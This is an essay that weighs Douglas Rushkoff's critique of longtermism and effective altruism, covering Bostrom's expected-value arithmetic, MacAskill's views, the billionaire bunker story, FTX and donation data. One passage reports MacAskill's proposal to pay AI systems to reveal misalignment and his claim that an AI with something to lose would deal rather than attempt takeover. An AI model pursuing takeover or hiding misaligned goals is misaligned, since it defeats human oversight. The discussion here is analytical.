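# Douglas Rushkoff on longtermism and effective altruism among technology billionaires

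## What effective altruists and longtermists believe, and who Rushkoff is

Douglas Rushkoff is an American media theorist who teaches at Queens College, City University of New York. He was an early enthusiast of internet culture and now criticizes the technology industry. He trained as a theatre director and has written novels and graphic novels, as well as books on media and economics such as *Present Shock* and *Throwing Rocks at the Google Bus*. Rushkoff told Justin Hendrix, in *Douglas Rushkoff on the Escape Fantasies of the Tech Billionaires* (2022), that the internet's pioneers were countercultural "weirdos" who ended up as scouts for the business people who took it over. In his book *Survival of the Richest* (2022) and on his podcast *Team Human*, he attacks what he calls the Mindset, the belief that enough money and technology let the rich escape harms they help to cause.

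Rushkoff argues that longtermism and effective altruism give rich technologists a moral excuse for harming living people. As he describes it, vast numbers of imagined future people or digital minds outweigh the people technologists hurt now.

The two ideas are separate, though, and the charge could hit one and miss the other.

### Effective altruism

In December 2011 seventeen people, including the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, settled on the name "effective altruism" while founding a centre to promote it. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) describes effective altruism as both using evidence and careful reasoning to find out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good, and acting on the answer. "Good" here means wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally, though MacAskill treats this as a working assumption. The definition includes no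 duty to give any particular amount.

The reasoning is easiest to see in health spending. Ord (2013), in *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, imagines a budget of $40,000 for fighting blindness. The money could train one guide dog in the United States or pay for more than 2,000 operations for the eye disease trachoma in Africa, at under $20 per cure. A later rough estimate puts the cost of reversing a case of severe visual impairment at $1,000, which lowers the ratio from more than 2,000 to one to about 40 to one.

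Ord's other evidence is stronger. He uses a standard reference on health costs to compare five ways of fighting HIV and AIDS, and finds that education for high-risk groups yields about 1,400 times as much health per dollar as surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer that AIDS patients develop. Across 108 health interventions, the gap between best and worst is about 15,000-fold. Ord grants that the real gap may be narrower, but even if the best options are ten times worse than they look and the worst ten times better, the best still yield 150 times as much health per dollar. A donor who ignores that gap lets people die whom the same money could have saved.

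Effective altruists compare whole causes in the same way as they compare treatments. MacAskill calls this cause-neutrality, meaning that no problem gets priority because it is close to home or personally important to the donor. In practice, most of the effort goes to global health and poverty, farmed animals, and catastrophic risks such as pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement, put 42 per cent of its 2017 spending into global health and development, 15 per cent into risks from AI, and 10 per cent each into biosecurity and farm animals.

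Earning to give, which means taking a high-paid job in order to donate much of the income, follows from the same arithmetic. If a few thousand dollars can save a child's life, a trader who gives away half of a large salary may save more lives than by working for a charity. MacAskill told Yascha Mounk, in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, that this is the best path only for a minority, and that nobody should take work that is seriously unethical by common-sense standards, even to donate the income. Which jobs this excludes depends on what counts as serious harm, and MacAskill concedes that a radical anti-capitalist might rule out much of the economy. He thinks quantitative trading is roughly neutral.

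A donor can accept every step so far but regard the far future as too speculative to guide a budget, and buy bed nets for children in malarial regions instead. GiveWell, which recommends charities based on trials and cost data, works exclusively on poverty. MacAskill cites a 2017 survey of the movement in which 41 per cent of respondents named extreme poverty as their top cause and 16 per cent named AI. A donor can also fund the prevention of catastrophes without being a longtermist. MacAskill told Mounk that the benefit to people alive today may by itself rival that of bed nets.

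### The longtermist argument

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The case for it rests on three premises:

1. Future people count equally. A life matters no less because it happens later.
2. There may be very many future people, far more than are alive now.
3. We can affect how their lives go, or whether they live at all.

If all three hold, the long-run future deserves much more attention than it gets.

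The first premise is less demanding than it may sound. Someone can believe that a child born in a thousand years matters as much as one born today and still owe special care to their own children or society. For the second premise, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) offer two benchmarks in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*: a typical mammal species at humanity's age would have more than 200,000 years left, and the Earth may stay habitable for about a billion years.

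The argument depends most on the third premise, which is also the hardest to establish because the effects of most actions become impossible to predict within decades. Greaves and MacAskill answer that some conditions last once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest case, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. A dictatorship kept in power by superintelligent AI might be another. They argue that we can therefore have a lasting effect on the far future by lowering the chance of ending up in such a condition.

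People who accept the premises still disagree about how much priority the long-run future should get. Moderate longtermists consider it one key priority among several, and *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) still defines longtermism that way. A moderate longtermist could give most of their money to help people alive today. Strong longtermists believe that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what we do today.

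Greaves and MacAskill divide strong longtermism into two claims. The *axiological* claim, about value, is that in the most important decisions people now face, such as where to give money or which career to choose, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The far future here begins about a century from now. The *deontic* claim, about duty, is that people ought to choose those options when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor and no serious moral constraint stands in the way. Greaves and MacAskill take the last condition to rule out atrocities.

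### Bostrom's sum

The arithmetic behind the strong form goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom explains why such risks are special with a thought experiment from Derek Parfit, who compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people see a larger difference between the first two outcomes, but Parfit thought the difference between the last two was larger, because only the death of everyone also prevents all later history.

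Bostrom puts a number on that history by means of expected value: the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving fifty lives, for instance, has an expected value of five lives. His most cautious estimate goes like this:

- Suppose that one billion people can live on Earth at a time, and that the planet stays habitable for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of a century each.
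- Suppose that some project cuts the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is a probability of 10⁻⁸.
- Multiply the two. The project is worth 10⁸ expected lives, or a hundred million.

So a reduction in risk too small for anyone to observe would count for as much as saving a hundred million people. Bostrom does not name a project that would achieve this reduction. His calculation also assumes that humanity, if it escapes the danger, survives for the full billion years. Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* uses this passage as its first example of how such estimates become inflated.

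The total is far larger if it includes digital minds, which are possible conscious beings that run on computers, such as uploaded humans and AI systems. Greaves and MacAskill say this is because such beings could survive long journeys between stars and could turn a given amount of energy into more conscious life than a body can. Philosophers disagree about whether a computer could be conscious, and the two side with those who think consciousness need not be biological. Bostrom estimates that a future of mostly digital minds would contain at least 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. That is 10³⁶ times his figure for biological humans on Earth.

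Bostrom then discounts this estimate heavily and finds that the discount hardly matters. Even if the estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, cutting the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point has an expected gain of 10³⁰ lives. (Bostrom's own text gives a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, but his stated inputs give a figure ten billion times larger.) His conclusion is the same with either figure, which is some reason for unease about calculations of this kind.

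Greaves and MacAskill try to show that strong longtermism does not depend on numbers like these. Their benchmark for helping people now is bed nets, which save one life for about every $4,000 spent, or 0.025 lives per $100. They then estimate what $100 would achieve against three extinction-level threats, using three guesses at the expected number of future beings. The smallest leaves out both digital minds and space settlement.

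| $100 spent on | Lives, if 10²⁴ future beings | Lives, if 10¹⁸ | Lives, if 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

In the last column, only AI still beats bed nets, and AI has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill say that there is no hard quantitative evidence for it. They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century is at least 0.1 per cent, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent the catastrophe in 1 per cent of the cases where it would otherwise happen. They consider both figures cautious. But someone who counts only biological people living on Earth and distrusts those two guesses will find no support for strong longtermism in this table.

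Greaves and MacAskill also worry about what philosophers call fanaticism. Suppose someone can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but whoever takes it will almost certainly save no one and let the thousand die. They consider this one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail, and conclude only tentatively that it does not.

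### MacAskill's position in 2025 and 2026

MacAskill defended these sums with reservations. He told Tyler Cowen in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022) that he was not a utilitarian, because he gives some credence to several moral views. He also said that something may be wrong with expected value when tiny probabilities are combined with enormous payoffs. That summer he published *What We Owe the Future*, which introduced many people to longtermism. He has since left an Oxford post for the research group Forethought and shifted most of his work to what AI may do within the lifetimes of people already born.

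The reason is speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* that AI able to accelerate research could compress a century of technological progress into about a decade. They list problems that would arrive together: new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies sustained with AI's help, a scramble for resources in space, and digital beings worthy of moral consideration. Making AI systems do what their developers intend would not solve all of these problems. MacAskill told Mounk that he does not consider the dangers of AI long-term issues. If he is right, protecting future people and protecting people alive today overlap far more than they did in Bostrom's calculation.

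MacAskill also no longer aims only at survival. In August 2025 he began *Better Futures*, a series of essays on how to improve the futures in which humanity survives. Forethought's *Our research* describes the series as a complement to work on avoiding catastrophe. He told Robert Wiblin (2026) in February that utopias tend to look dystopian before long, so rather than offer a blueprint, he would aim for what he calls "viatopia", a state from which society can still steer itself towards something good. In the meantime, he wants power to be widely spread. He acknowledges that many people who worry about existential risk prefer to concentrate it, but objects that the people who reach supreme power can rarely be trusted with it.

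In the same interview, he discusses digital minds in terms of practical policy. He proposes giving AI systems income and welfare standards, and paying them to reveal that they are misaligned, meaning their goals conflict with those of the people who built them. He thinks an AI that dislikes gambles and has something to lose would rather make a deal than attempt a takeover. He expects AI rights to become a mainstream concern within five years.

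MacAskill's new theory of population ethics, which he calls the saturation view, is more surprising given where longtermism started. It holds that variety has value in itself and that each further copy of the same kind of life adds less than the one before. Total value therefore has an upper limit, and filling the universe with replicas of one blissful digital mind would be a poor use of it. Anyone who adopts the theory can no longer multiply the value of one life by 10⁵², as Bostrom did. MacAskill admits the ugly implication that further suffering of a kind that already exists can matter only up to a limit, however many beings endure it.

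MacAskill also does not support the technology billionaires' best-known escape plan, settling Mars as a backup for civilisation. When Mounk asked him, he called the arguments for it "very bad" and said that a refuge on the seabed, underground or in Antarctica would be cheaper and much easier to live in.

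## From billionaires' bunkers to longtermism, 2018 to autumn 2022

Rushkoff's criticism began with billionaires' bunkers rather than with Mars. In 2017 he agreed to speak about the future of technology at a private resort for about half his annual salary as a professor, the largest fee he had ever been offered. He expected an audience of about a hundred investment bankers. In his 2018 essay *Survival of the Richest*, he describes sitting at a plain round table with five very rich men who had no interest in his prepared talk.

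The men first asked investors' questions, such as whether to choose Ethereum or bitcoin. Then they asked whether New Zealand or Alaska would suffer less from climate change, and whether the futurist Ray Kurzweil's consciousness would survive a move into a computer. The head of a brokerage house, who had nearly finished building an underground bunker, asked how to keep authority over his guards after "the event", the men's term for whatever disaster would bring society down.

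That question took up the rest of the hour. The men asked what would stop the guards from choosing their own leader once money was worthless. They considered putting combination locks on the food, making the guards wear disciplinary collars, or building robots to replace them. Rushkoff advised them to treat their guards very well now, and to run their businesses in the same spirit to make an "event" less likely. They found this amusing and were not convinced.

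### The story in 2018 and in 2022

In the 2018 essay, all five men come from "the upper echelon of the hedge fund world". Rushkoff retold the story in September 2022 in an *Observer* article, *Step this way and escape the apocalypse*, which follows the opening of his new book. In that version, the men come from tech investing as well as hedge funds, and at least two are billionaires. He told Hendrix the same week that two were definitely billionaires and the other three probably close to it.

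The two versions don't contradict each other, since hedge funds invest in technology and Rushkoff already calls the men "the billionaires" later in the 2018 essay. But the book's subtitle is *Escape Fantasies of the Tech Billionaires*, and nobody in the earliest version of its opening story is identifiably a technologist. Rushkoff doesn't name the men in either version, so readers can't check who they were.

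He also changed his account of what the men wanted. In 2018 he wrote that they wanted practical advice, but in 2022 he asked why they would hire a media theorist when they could have hired a security expert, and concluded that they wanted him to evaluate "the philosophy and mathematics" behind their commitment to escape. Yet he reports no argument from any of them for leaving everyone else behind. The words he remembers hearing are individuality, sovereignty, governance and autonomy, which suggest libertarianism. Someone moved by longtermism would more likely have talked about extinction or future generations.

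Rushkoff mentions neither longtermism nor effective altruism in either version. In 2018 he criticizes transhumanism, the hope of using technology to outgrow the human body and its limits. He writes that the five men, for all their wealth, "don't believe they can affect the future". In this they were the opposite of longtermists, whose argument depends on the premise that we can.

One passage of the 2018 essay comes close to his later charge. Rushkoff complains that academics and journalists debate whether robots should have rights, or whether the first Mars colonies should be democracies, while slave labour goes into smartphones and peasant children pick through toxic electronic waste. He blames a habit of treating the future as a fixed outcome to bet on, which excuses people from responsibility for what they do now. He later finds a different excuse in longtermism, that the future is valuable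 enough to justify harm today. Nobody can consistently use both excuses, because the second works only if our choices change what happens.

### The Mindset and the insulation equation

The book sets out to explain the outlook of men like these. In a post announcing it, *Escape Fantasies of the Tech Billionaires* (2022), Rushkoff writes that the Mindset leads the wealthy to think money and technology exempt them even from physics, economics and morality. He then lists what it rests on:

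- a strictly atheistic and materialist faith in science
- confidence that technology can solve any problem
- a preference for the either-or choices of digital code
- a view of human relationships as markets
- a fear of nature and of women
- a need to see one's own contributions as without precedent
- an urge to dominate whatever is unknown

Rushkoff also describes "going meta", his phrase for moving up a level of abstraction when the current one stops being profitable. Traders do it when they move from shares to derivatives, and Mark Zuckerberg did it when he announced a virtual world after Facebook's growth slowed.

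The insulation equation is Rushkoff's term for how he thinks such people calculate what they must earn to shield themselves from the damage they cause by earning it. One of his examples is the printer maker Epson. By his account, its printers shut down after a set number of pages, supposedly because a sponge inside might leak ink, and customers throw them away. He imagines an executive who understands climate change but approves the design anyway, hoping to get rich enough to escape the consequences. He cites nobody at Epson who reasoned this way.

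He doesn't limit the outlook to billionaires. When he lived in Brooklyn, a mugger held him up at gunpoint as he took out the garbage. He posted a warning to a neighbourhood email list, and the first two replies came from people angry that naming the street would lower the value of their homes.

The equation may well work for a single rich person, because the extra income protects that person alone while the damage spreads over eight billion people. It fails when many people make the same choice, or when the damage becomes too great for money to keep out. Rushkoff believes the damage is already that great. In his summary of *Survival of the Richest* for the Next Big Idea Club, he says that people could once earn enough to leave a bad neighbourhood, but that nobody can move away when the whole world is turning into one. His evidence is mostly practical. A contaminated crop in a sealed underground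 garden has no replacement, and a private island needs regular deliveries of food and spare parts. These are good reasons to doubt that a bunker would work for years, though they matter less for a stay of a few months.

The insulation equation is also selfish, unlike Bostrom's calculation. His counts everyone who might ever live, so the survival of the person doing the counting makes almost no difference to the total. A billionaire could believe in the Mindset without caring about future generations, and a longtermist could think private bunkers are a waste of money.

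### How far the book is about longtermism

In his essay *Embracing Apocalypse* (2026), Rushkoff called *Survival of the Richest* a book about "longtermist, transhumanist, tech-solutionist billionaires". The last two labels fit, but the first is mostly hindsight. Hendrix told him on publication day, 6 September 2022, that the word "longtermism" does not appear in the book, and Rushkoff did not object. He also uses neither that word nor "effective altruism" in the *Observer* article, the announcement or his summary of the book's main points.

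He does, however, attack something similar in the book. Eveline Chao's *Douglas Rushkoff ’83 Explains the Post-Apocalyptic Plans of the Rich* (2022) quotes a passage in which he criticizes technological fixes for "a disregard for existing conditions on the ground". In the announcement he objects to people who ignore present harms for the sake of promised gains. These criticisms apply equally well to a property developer or a five-year plan, and they don't involve the premises that set longtermism apart, such as the equal worth of future people, though a reader who already knew about longtermism could easily recognize it in them. In the same announcement Rushkoff recommends "more thoughtful, long-term thinking" as a remedy for the Mindset.

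Other writers made the connection at about the time the book came out. MacAskill was promoting *What We Owe the Future* that August, and longtermism was suddenly in the newspapers. On 5 September, Rohitha Naraharisetty's *How ‘Longtermism’ Is Helping the Tech Elite Justify Ruining the World* (2022) used Rushkoff's bunker story to introduce longtermism. The next day Hendrix asked Rushkoff about the philosophy directly.

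Rushkoff answered that some long-term thinking is "a beautiful thing", but said that Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and others believe 90 trillion people will one day live in space, and that their joy outweighs the pain of the 8 billion alive now. He referred to their tweets but quoted none. He objected that sacrificing people in the present for an imagined future always leaves the world worse off. This is a prediction about results, so he was still judging by consequences, as the longtermists do. He was also willing to ask living people to give things up for the climate, and suggested that everyone might get one trip to Europe in a lifetime. He seems to oppose making other people sacrifice for a future they haven't chosen, which is a better objection than the one he gave.

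### The Crazy Town interview

On 2 November 2022, Rushkoff attacked longtermism at much greater length on *Crazy Town*, a podcast from the Post Carbon Institute (2022), an environmental think tank. When the host, Asher Miller, asked whether he had heard of longtermism, Rushkoff placed it within an "almost quasi-fascist" worldview in which the ends justify the means.

Rushkoff said that Stewart Brand, the writer and technology advocate, had helped to revive the idea with the Clock of the Long Now, a clock designed to run for 10,000 years. Rushkoff did not object to that in itself, but he said problems arose when very long-term thinking merged with Silicon Valley's belief that every solution must work on an enormous scale.

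This is doubtful as a history of longtermism. In *Against Jackpot-Longtermism*, published that August, the political communication scholar David Karpf writes that one "isn't quite the same" as the other, but also not very different. The Long Now Foundation, which is building the clock, came out of the West Coast technology scene of the late 1990s, while longtermism came out of moral philosophy at Oxford and Cambridge. Longtermists add the calculation that puts preventing extinction first. That calculation couldn't justify the clock, which does nothing to stop a pandemic or an asteroid.

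Karpf has a better reason for grouping the two. Danny Hillis, who first proposed the clock, had also founded a company to speed up cancer research. In 2011 he said the clock was the more important project because it would matter to more people over the long run. Karpf, who has lost friends and relatives to cancer, would like a cure sooner. He also points out that Jeff Bezos is paying for the clock and owns the mountain where it is being built.

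Rushkoff next complained that people who focus on the far future stop seeing what is happening to those around them and become willing to "stamp on" somebody to get there. He described effective altruism as the idea that you needn't worry much about what you do if you put a lot of money into long-term solutions. This is a poor description, because much of the movement's money goes to global health and MacAskill rules out seriously unethical work. It may still describe how some rich donors use the idea, but Rushkoff didn't name any.

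He then told listeners that if an idea is completely compatible with capitalism, there is probably something wrong with it, because capitalism may be the underlying problem. That test would flag far too many ideas. Buying bed nets is compatible with capitalism, and so is the philanthropy of Bill Gates and Warren Buffett, whom Rushkoff went on to call closer to his own position than Musk or Thiel. The test is more reasonable as a prompt for suspicion, since people who do well out of the present economy have little reason to question an idea that leaves it alone. He also suggested asking whether an idea draws attention away from people who are suffering now, such as those standing knee-deep in floodwater in Pakistan. This question is more useful, because anyone can check where the believers' money and effort go.

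Miller, who brought up the figure of 10⁴⁵ future humans, asked whether the billionaires believed any of this or were using it cynically. "They do and they don't," Rushkoff replied. He first offered an armchair diagnosis, attributing their detachment to "spectrum disorders", and then compared their reasoning to that of the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham "on steroids". In this version, 500 trillion humans would be spread through space within a couple of thousand years. The eight billion alive now would be the "larval stage" of a winged species, and only the very rich and the technologists would grow wings.

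That figure is more than five times the one he had given Hendrix two months earlier, and he gave no source for either. Both are far smaller than Miller's number or Bostrom's 10⁵² digital lives. The exact figure hardly matters to Rushkoff's case, since he objects to weighing people against each other at all. The larva comparison is a bigger problem because it implies that people alive today are worth less than their successors, an old transhumanist theme that he had already attacked in 2018. In the longtermist argument, each living person counts as much as each future one, and present people are outweighed only because there are so few of them. Anyone harmed for the sake of the future may not care about the difference, but a critic has to answer the argument that longtermists make.

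Rushkoff answered the question of sincerity more fully with a story about ayahuasca, a psychedelic drink from the Amazon. He said that a "tech bro" sent to take it with a shaman will have a real revelation, but one that fits the assumptions he arrived with. On this view, the billionaires are sincere, and their position in the economy has shaped their beliefs.

Miller then defended part of longtermism, saying that concern for future generations is important and that people and institutions tend to give the future too little weight. Rushkoff agreed, but asked what our responsibility to those generations is, and whether it means starting from scratch or learning from history. He then described technology founders as children who had left college before studying economics or philosophy. That may be fair to some founders, but it doesn't apply to Bostrom, Greaves or MacAskill, who are professional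 philosophers. It also doesn't settle how much we owe to people who don't exist yet.

Karpf would answer that question by applying a discount rate, so that people count for less the further in the future they live. At even 1 per cent a year, a death 500 years from now would count for about 1/150 of a death today, and Bostrom's billion years of human life on Earth would count for only about as much as a century at today's weight. Karpf wants the rate to rise over time, which would shrink the total further. Miller, who thinks we already discount the future too much, would presumably disagree.

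Rushkoff's main accusation, made later in the interview, was that these men use longtermism to justify their daily business. They can argue that the long-term good a taxi-hailing company will do for humanity is worth the tent villages around its headquarters. Companies used to pretend that such harms did not exist, he said, and now they can call them justified. He also connected longtermism to his idea of going meta. You buy derivatives when shares stop paying, and you "become a longtermist" when you can no longer make money in the present.

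### Testing the charge of rationalization

It would suit a billionaire to believe that the far future outweighs the harm his company does, but that does not make the belief false. Vaccine makers profit from the true belief that vaccines work. Rushkoff himself is paid to criticize rich technologists, and this is no reason to think he is wrong. To show that longtermism is an excuse, he would have to show that the people who profess it would behave the same way without it.

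That is hard but not impossible to establish. One could compare what people did before and after they took up longtermism, or compare them with equally rich rivals who never did. The most informative cases would be those where acting on the belief would cost the believer a lot of money.

Rushkoff made no such comparison in 2018 or 2022, although some of his examples point towards one. The five men at the resort planned to abandon everyone else without any appeal to future generations. In the book he traces today's technology companies back to the British and Dutch East India companies, which exploited and killed people long before anyone had heard of existential risk. Such conduct doesn't require longtermism. This supports the claim that longtermism is only an excuse, but it weakens the claim that longtermism is dangerous, because talking the executives out of it would protect nobody if they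 would have done the same things anyway.

An excuse can still do harm if it eases the conscience of someone who would otherwise have stopped, or if it wins over employees, donors and officials who would otherwise have objected. This seems to me the most plausible reading of Rushkoff's charge, but it needs evidence that somebody would have stopped or objected without the excuse. It also fits badly with his claim, in his summary of the book, that billionaires do not respond to other people's pain, because people who feel nothing for those they hurt have little use for an excuse. He attributes that claim to studies he doesn't name, and likens the lack of response to brain damage.

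The book most lacks evidence about motives. A reviewer for The Conversation objected that Rushkoff had not interviewed any of the tech billionaires he writes about, and so "doesn't really know what motivates them", or at least not fully. He had met the five men at the resort and has known people in the industry for decades, but he said on *Crazy Town* that the people he had tried to argue with about these ideas were mostly authors and podcasters rather than billionaires. He had also told Hendrix that he was trying to blame a mindset more than individuals. That is a reasonable aim for a cultural critic, but calling a belief an excuse is a claim about particular people's motives.

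The same reviewer found the Mindset "frustratingly vague", since it stands at various points for libertarianism, growth-based capitalism, colonialism and narcissism. Rushkoff calls the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein the model of a "transhumanist billionaire prepper", but the reviewer objected that there is no record of Epstein expecting society to collapse or preparing for it. When a concept is this loose, almost anything a rich man does will seem to confirm it. New Humanist's reviewer liked the book more and thought Rushkoff had a point, but also found it a little too scornful in places and lacking in substance.

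Karpf makes a similar charge about rich men and their excuses, but his other argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He borrows the "Jackpot" from William Gibson's novels, a slow collapse through drought, crop failure and disease that kills 80 per cent of humanity. The survivors build a rich and technologically advanced world. Over a long enough period the population recovers and the deaths barely affect the total, so a longtermist would have to rank the Jackpot far below a catastrophe that killed everyone. A longtermist could reply that civilisation might never recover from such a collapse, which would make it an existential risk too. If recovery were certain, though, Karpf would be right about the arithmetic.

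## FTX, billionaire giving and the AI race, late 2022 to 2025

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, nine days after the *Crazy Town* interview. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had said he was getting rich to give the money away. Rushkoff had been attacking such donors without naming one, and FTX's collapse gave him an example he could name.

### Bankman-Fried and effective altruism

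Bankman-Fried had started two companies: Alameda Research, which traded cryptocurrency, and FTX, an exchange where customers traded it. By the end of 2021 investors valued FTX at $40 billion. In late 2022 a leaked Alameda balance sheet frightened FTX's customers, who tried to withdraw their deposits and found that FTX could not pay. An exchange, unlike a bank, is supposed to keep deposits rather than lend them out. MacAskill told Spencer Greenberg, in Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), that over a million people could not get their money out. Three senior colleagues pleaded guilty, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and he is serving a 25-year sentence.

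Bankman-Fried had close ties to effective altruism. He first met someone from the movement in person in 2012, when he had lunch with MacAskill. He then took a job at the trading firm Jane Street and, by MacAskill's guess, gave away about half of his pay, mainly to animal charities but also to the movement's own organisations. In 2022 he financed the Future Fund, which aimed to reduce existential risks and had MacAskill as an unpaid adviser. The fund planned to give about $100 million in a year and eventually many billions.

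Soon after the crash, on Plutopia News Network's *Douglas Rushkoff*, Rushkoff described effective altruism as the idea that making money and donating some of it does more good than doing good directly. By his account, believers can stop worrying about whether their business hurts people if they make "a ton of money" and give 5 per cent to charity.

The 5 per cent figure is wrong, since MacAskill told Mounk that people who earn to give should consider donating half their income or more. Rushkoff's point about harmful work has more support. MacAskill now advises against seriously unethical careers, but Torres's *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) cites an earlier paper in which MacAskill discussed earning money at "immoral organizations" to donate it. The usual argument for taking such a job is that if you refuse it, somebody else will do the same harm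 and probably keep the salary. Anyone who wants a lucrative job can use this argument, which is a good reason to distrust it. It can't excuse what happened at FTX, because nobody else would have misused the deposits if Bankman-Fried had left them alone.

MacAskill also told Greenberg that the fraud was wrong by utilitarian standards, because it did enormous harm and utilitarians have recommended firm moral rules for centuries. He doubts that Bankman-Fried made any calculation. He cites Eugene Soltes, a Harvard Business School professor whose work on white-collar criminals finds that they rarely weigh the pros and cons. More often they slip into crime without much thought while everyone praises them. MacAskill has an interest in this explanation, because it largely clears the ideas he promotes of blame.

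Greenberg brought up evidence on the other side, an interview in which Bankman-Fried said he would bet the whole world on a gamble with slightly positive expected value. If the gamble had a 51 per cent chance of doubling everything of value and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it, each bet would raise the expected value by 2 per cent. After ten bets the expected value would be 22 per cent higher, but the chance that anything was left would be about 1 in 840. Taking such bets is a version of the fanaticism that worries Greaves and MacAskill, and someone who reasons this way will see little point in keeping reserves. MacAskill accepts that a careless attitude to losses may have contributed. He also wonders about "moral licensing", a disputed finding that people who have done one good thing feel freer to do a bad one. If that happened here, Rushkoff is partly right, even if Bankman-Fried made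 no calculation.

Bankman-Fried's generosity may also have made other people less wary of him. Torres accuses MacAskill and others of repeating a myth that Bankman-Fried lived modestly, when his home was a $35 million penthouse. Colleagues who left Alameda after a dispute in 2017 had called him reckless. MacAskill was in touch with them, but when the companies later succeeded and leading venture capital firms backed them, he took this as a sign that the complaints had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured. The venture capitalists, who were looking for profits, were fooled too. MacAskill told Mounk that having introduced Bankman-Fried to the movement was "a matter of great shame". He now argues for oversight that doesn't rely on anyone's good character.

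Rushkoff retold the story in *Summer of Ludd and the New Presentist Activism* (July 2026) and got several things wrong. He calls Bankman-Fried the movement's "primary billionaire benefactor", a description that fits Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, and his wife Cari Tuna much better. Their grantmaking organization, Coefficient Giving, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Rushkoff is right that Bankman-Fried's money was meant for longtermist projects, but he includes "geo-engineering" among them, whereas MacAskill remembers discussing AI, pandemics and nuclear war at the Future Fund.

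Rushkoff then attributes the disaster to dropping out of college before studying history, economics or moral philosophy. But Bankman-Fried graduated from MIT with a physics degree, and he had more exposure to moral philosophy than most people who run companies. His parents, both law professors at Stanford, raised him as a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results, and MacAskill remembers discussing technical points of moral philosophy with him when they met.

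### The *Guardian* essay

In *‘We will coup whoever we want!’* (November 2023), Rushkoff extended his criticism from one donor to today's billionaire philanthropists as a group. He writes that they, "frequently espousing" effective altruism, give to their own organisations, often in their own stock, and decide for themselves how to spend the money. His examples are the Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people $100,000 to build things instead of going to college, "Musk's X Prize", and Singularity University.

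The Thiel Fellowship, the X Prize and Singularity University are not part of the effective altruism movement. Peter Thiel announced his fellowship in 2010. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded the X Prize in the 1990s and started Singularity University with Ray Kurzweil in 2008. Elon Musk has funded some X Prize contests but did not found the organization. All three programs are older than the name "effective altruism". They reward bold technology, and their founders did not start by asking which use of the money would save the most lives.

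Rushkoff contrasts these donors with past industrialists, who he says gave to existing hospitals, libraries and universities. But the historian Benjamin Soskis points out in AsiaOne's report that John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie also set up their own institutions. The complaint about control is fair, and it applies to Coefficient Giving, which Moskovitz and Tuna created, but it applies equally to rich donors with no connection to effective altruism.

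### TESCREAL

Three months before the essay, in August 2023, Rushkoff had interviewed the philosopher Émile P. Torres on his podcast. Team Human's *Émile P. Torres* spells out the label that Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru had coined for a group of related beliefs, TESCREAL:

- transhumanism
- extropianism, an earlier and more libertarian form of it
- singularitarianism, the expectation that machine intelligence will soon race past ours
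- cosmism, the hope of spreading through space
- rationalism, here an online community devoted to better reasoning
- effective altruism
- longtermism

Torres worked as a research assistant to Kurzweil and wrote for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

The label is useful as history, since some of the same people helped build several of these movements. Bostrom, whose calculations underlie strong longtermism, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. The label is much less useful for working out what any one person believes, because it groups someone who buys bed nets after reading GiveWell with someone who hopes to live forever by uploading their mind to a computer. Rushkoff had attacked transhumanism in 2018 and longtermism in 2022, and the grouping makes it easy for him to treat evidence about one as evidence about the other.

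### Where the money goes

Rushkoff's own test was whether an idea draws attention away from people who are suffering now. In the most recent figures, from *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, Moore (2026) estimates that the movement's funders and charity evaluators directed about $2 billion in 2025, up from $1.2 billion the year before. Half of the 2025 total came through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025.

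| Cause, 2025 | All funders | Coefficient Giving | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 50% | 35% | 70% |
| Catastrophic risks | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| Animal welfare | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Climate change | 5% | not listed | 10% |
| Other or unknown | 5% | 5% | 5% |

About $1 billion went to improving the health of people alive now, mostly in poor countries, and about $600 million to reducing catastrophic risks. GiveWell (2026) estimates that the $427 million it directed in its 2025 reporting year will save 86,000 lives. These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that effective altruists neglect people alive now.

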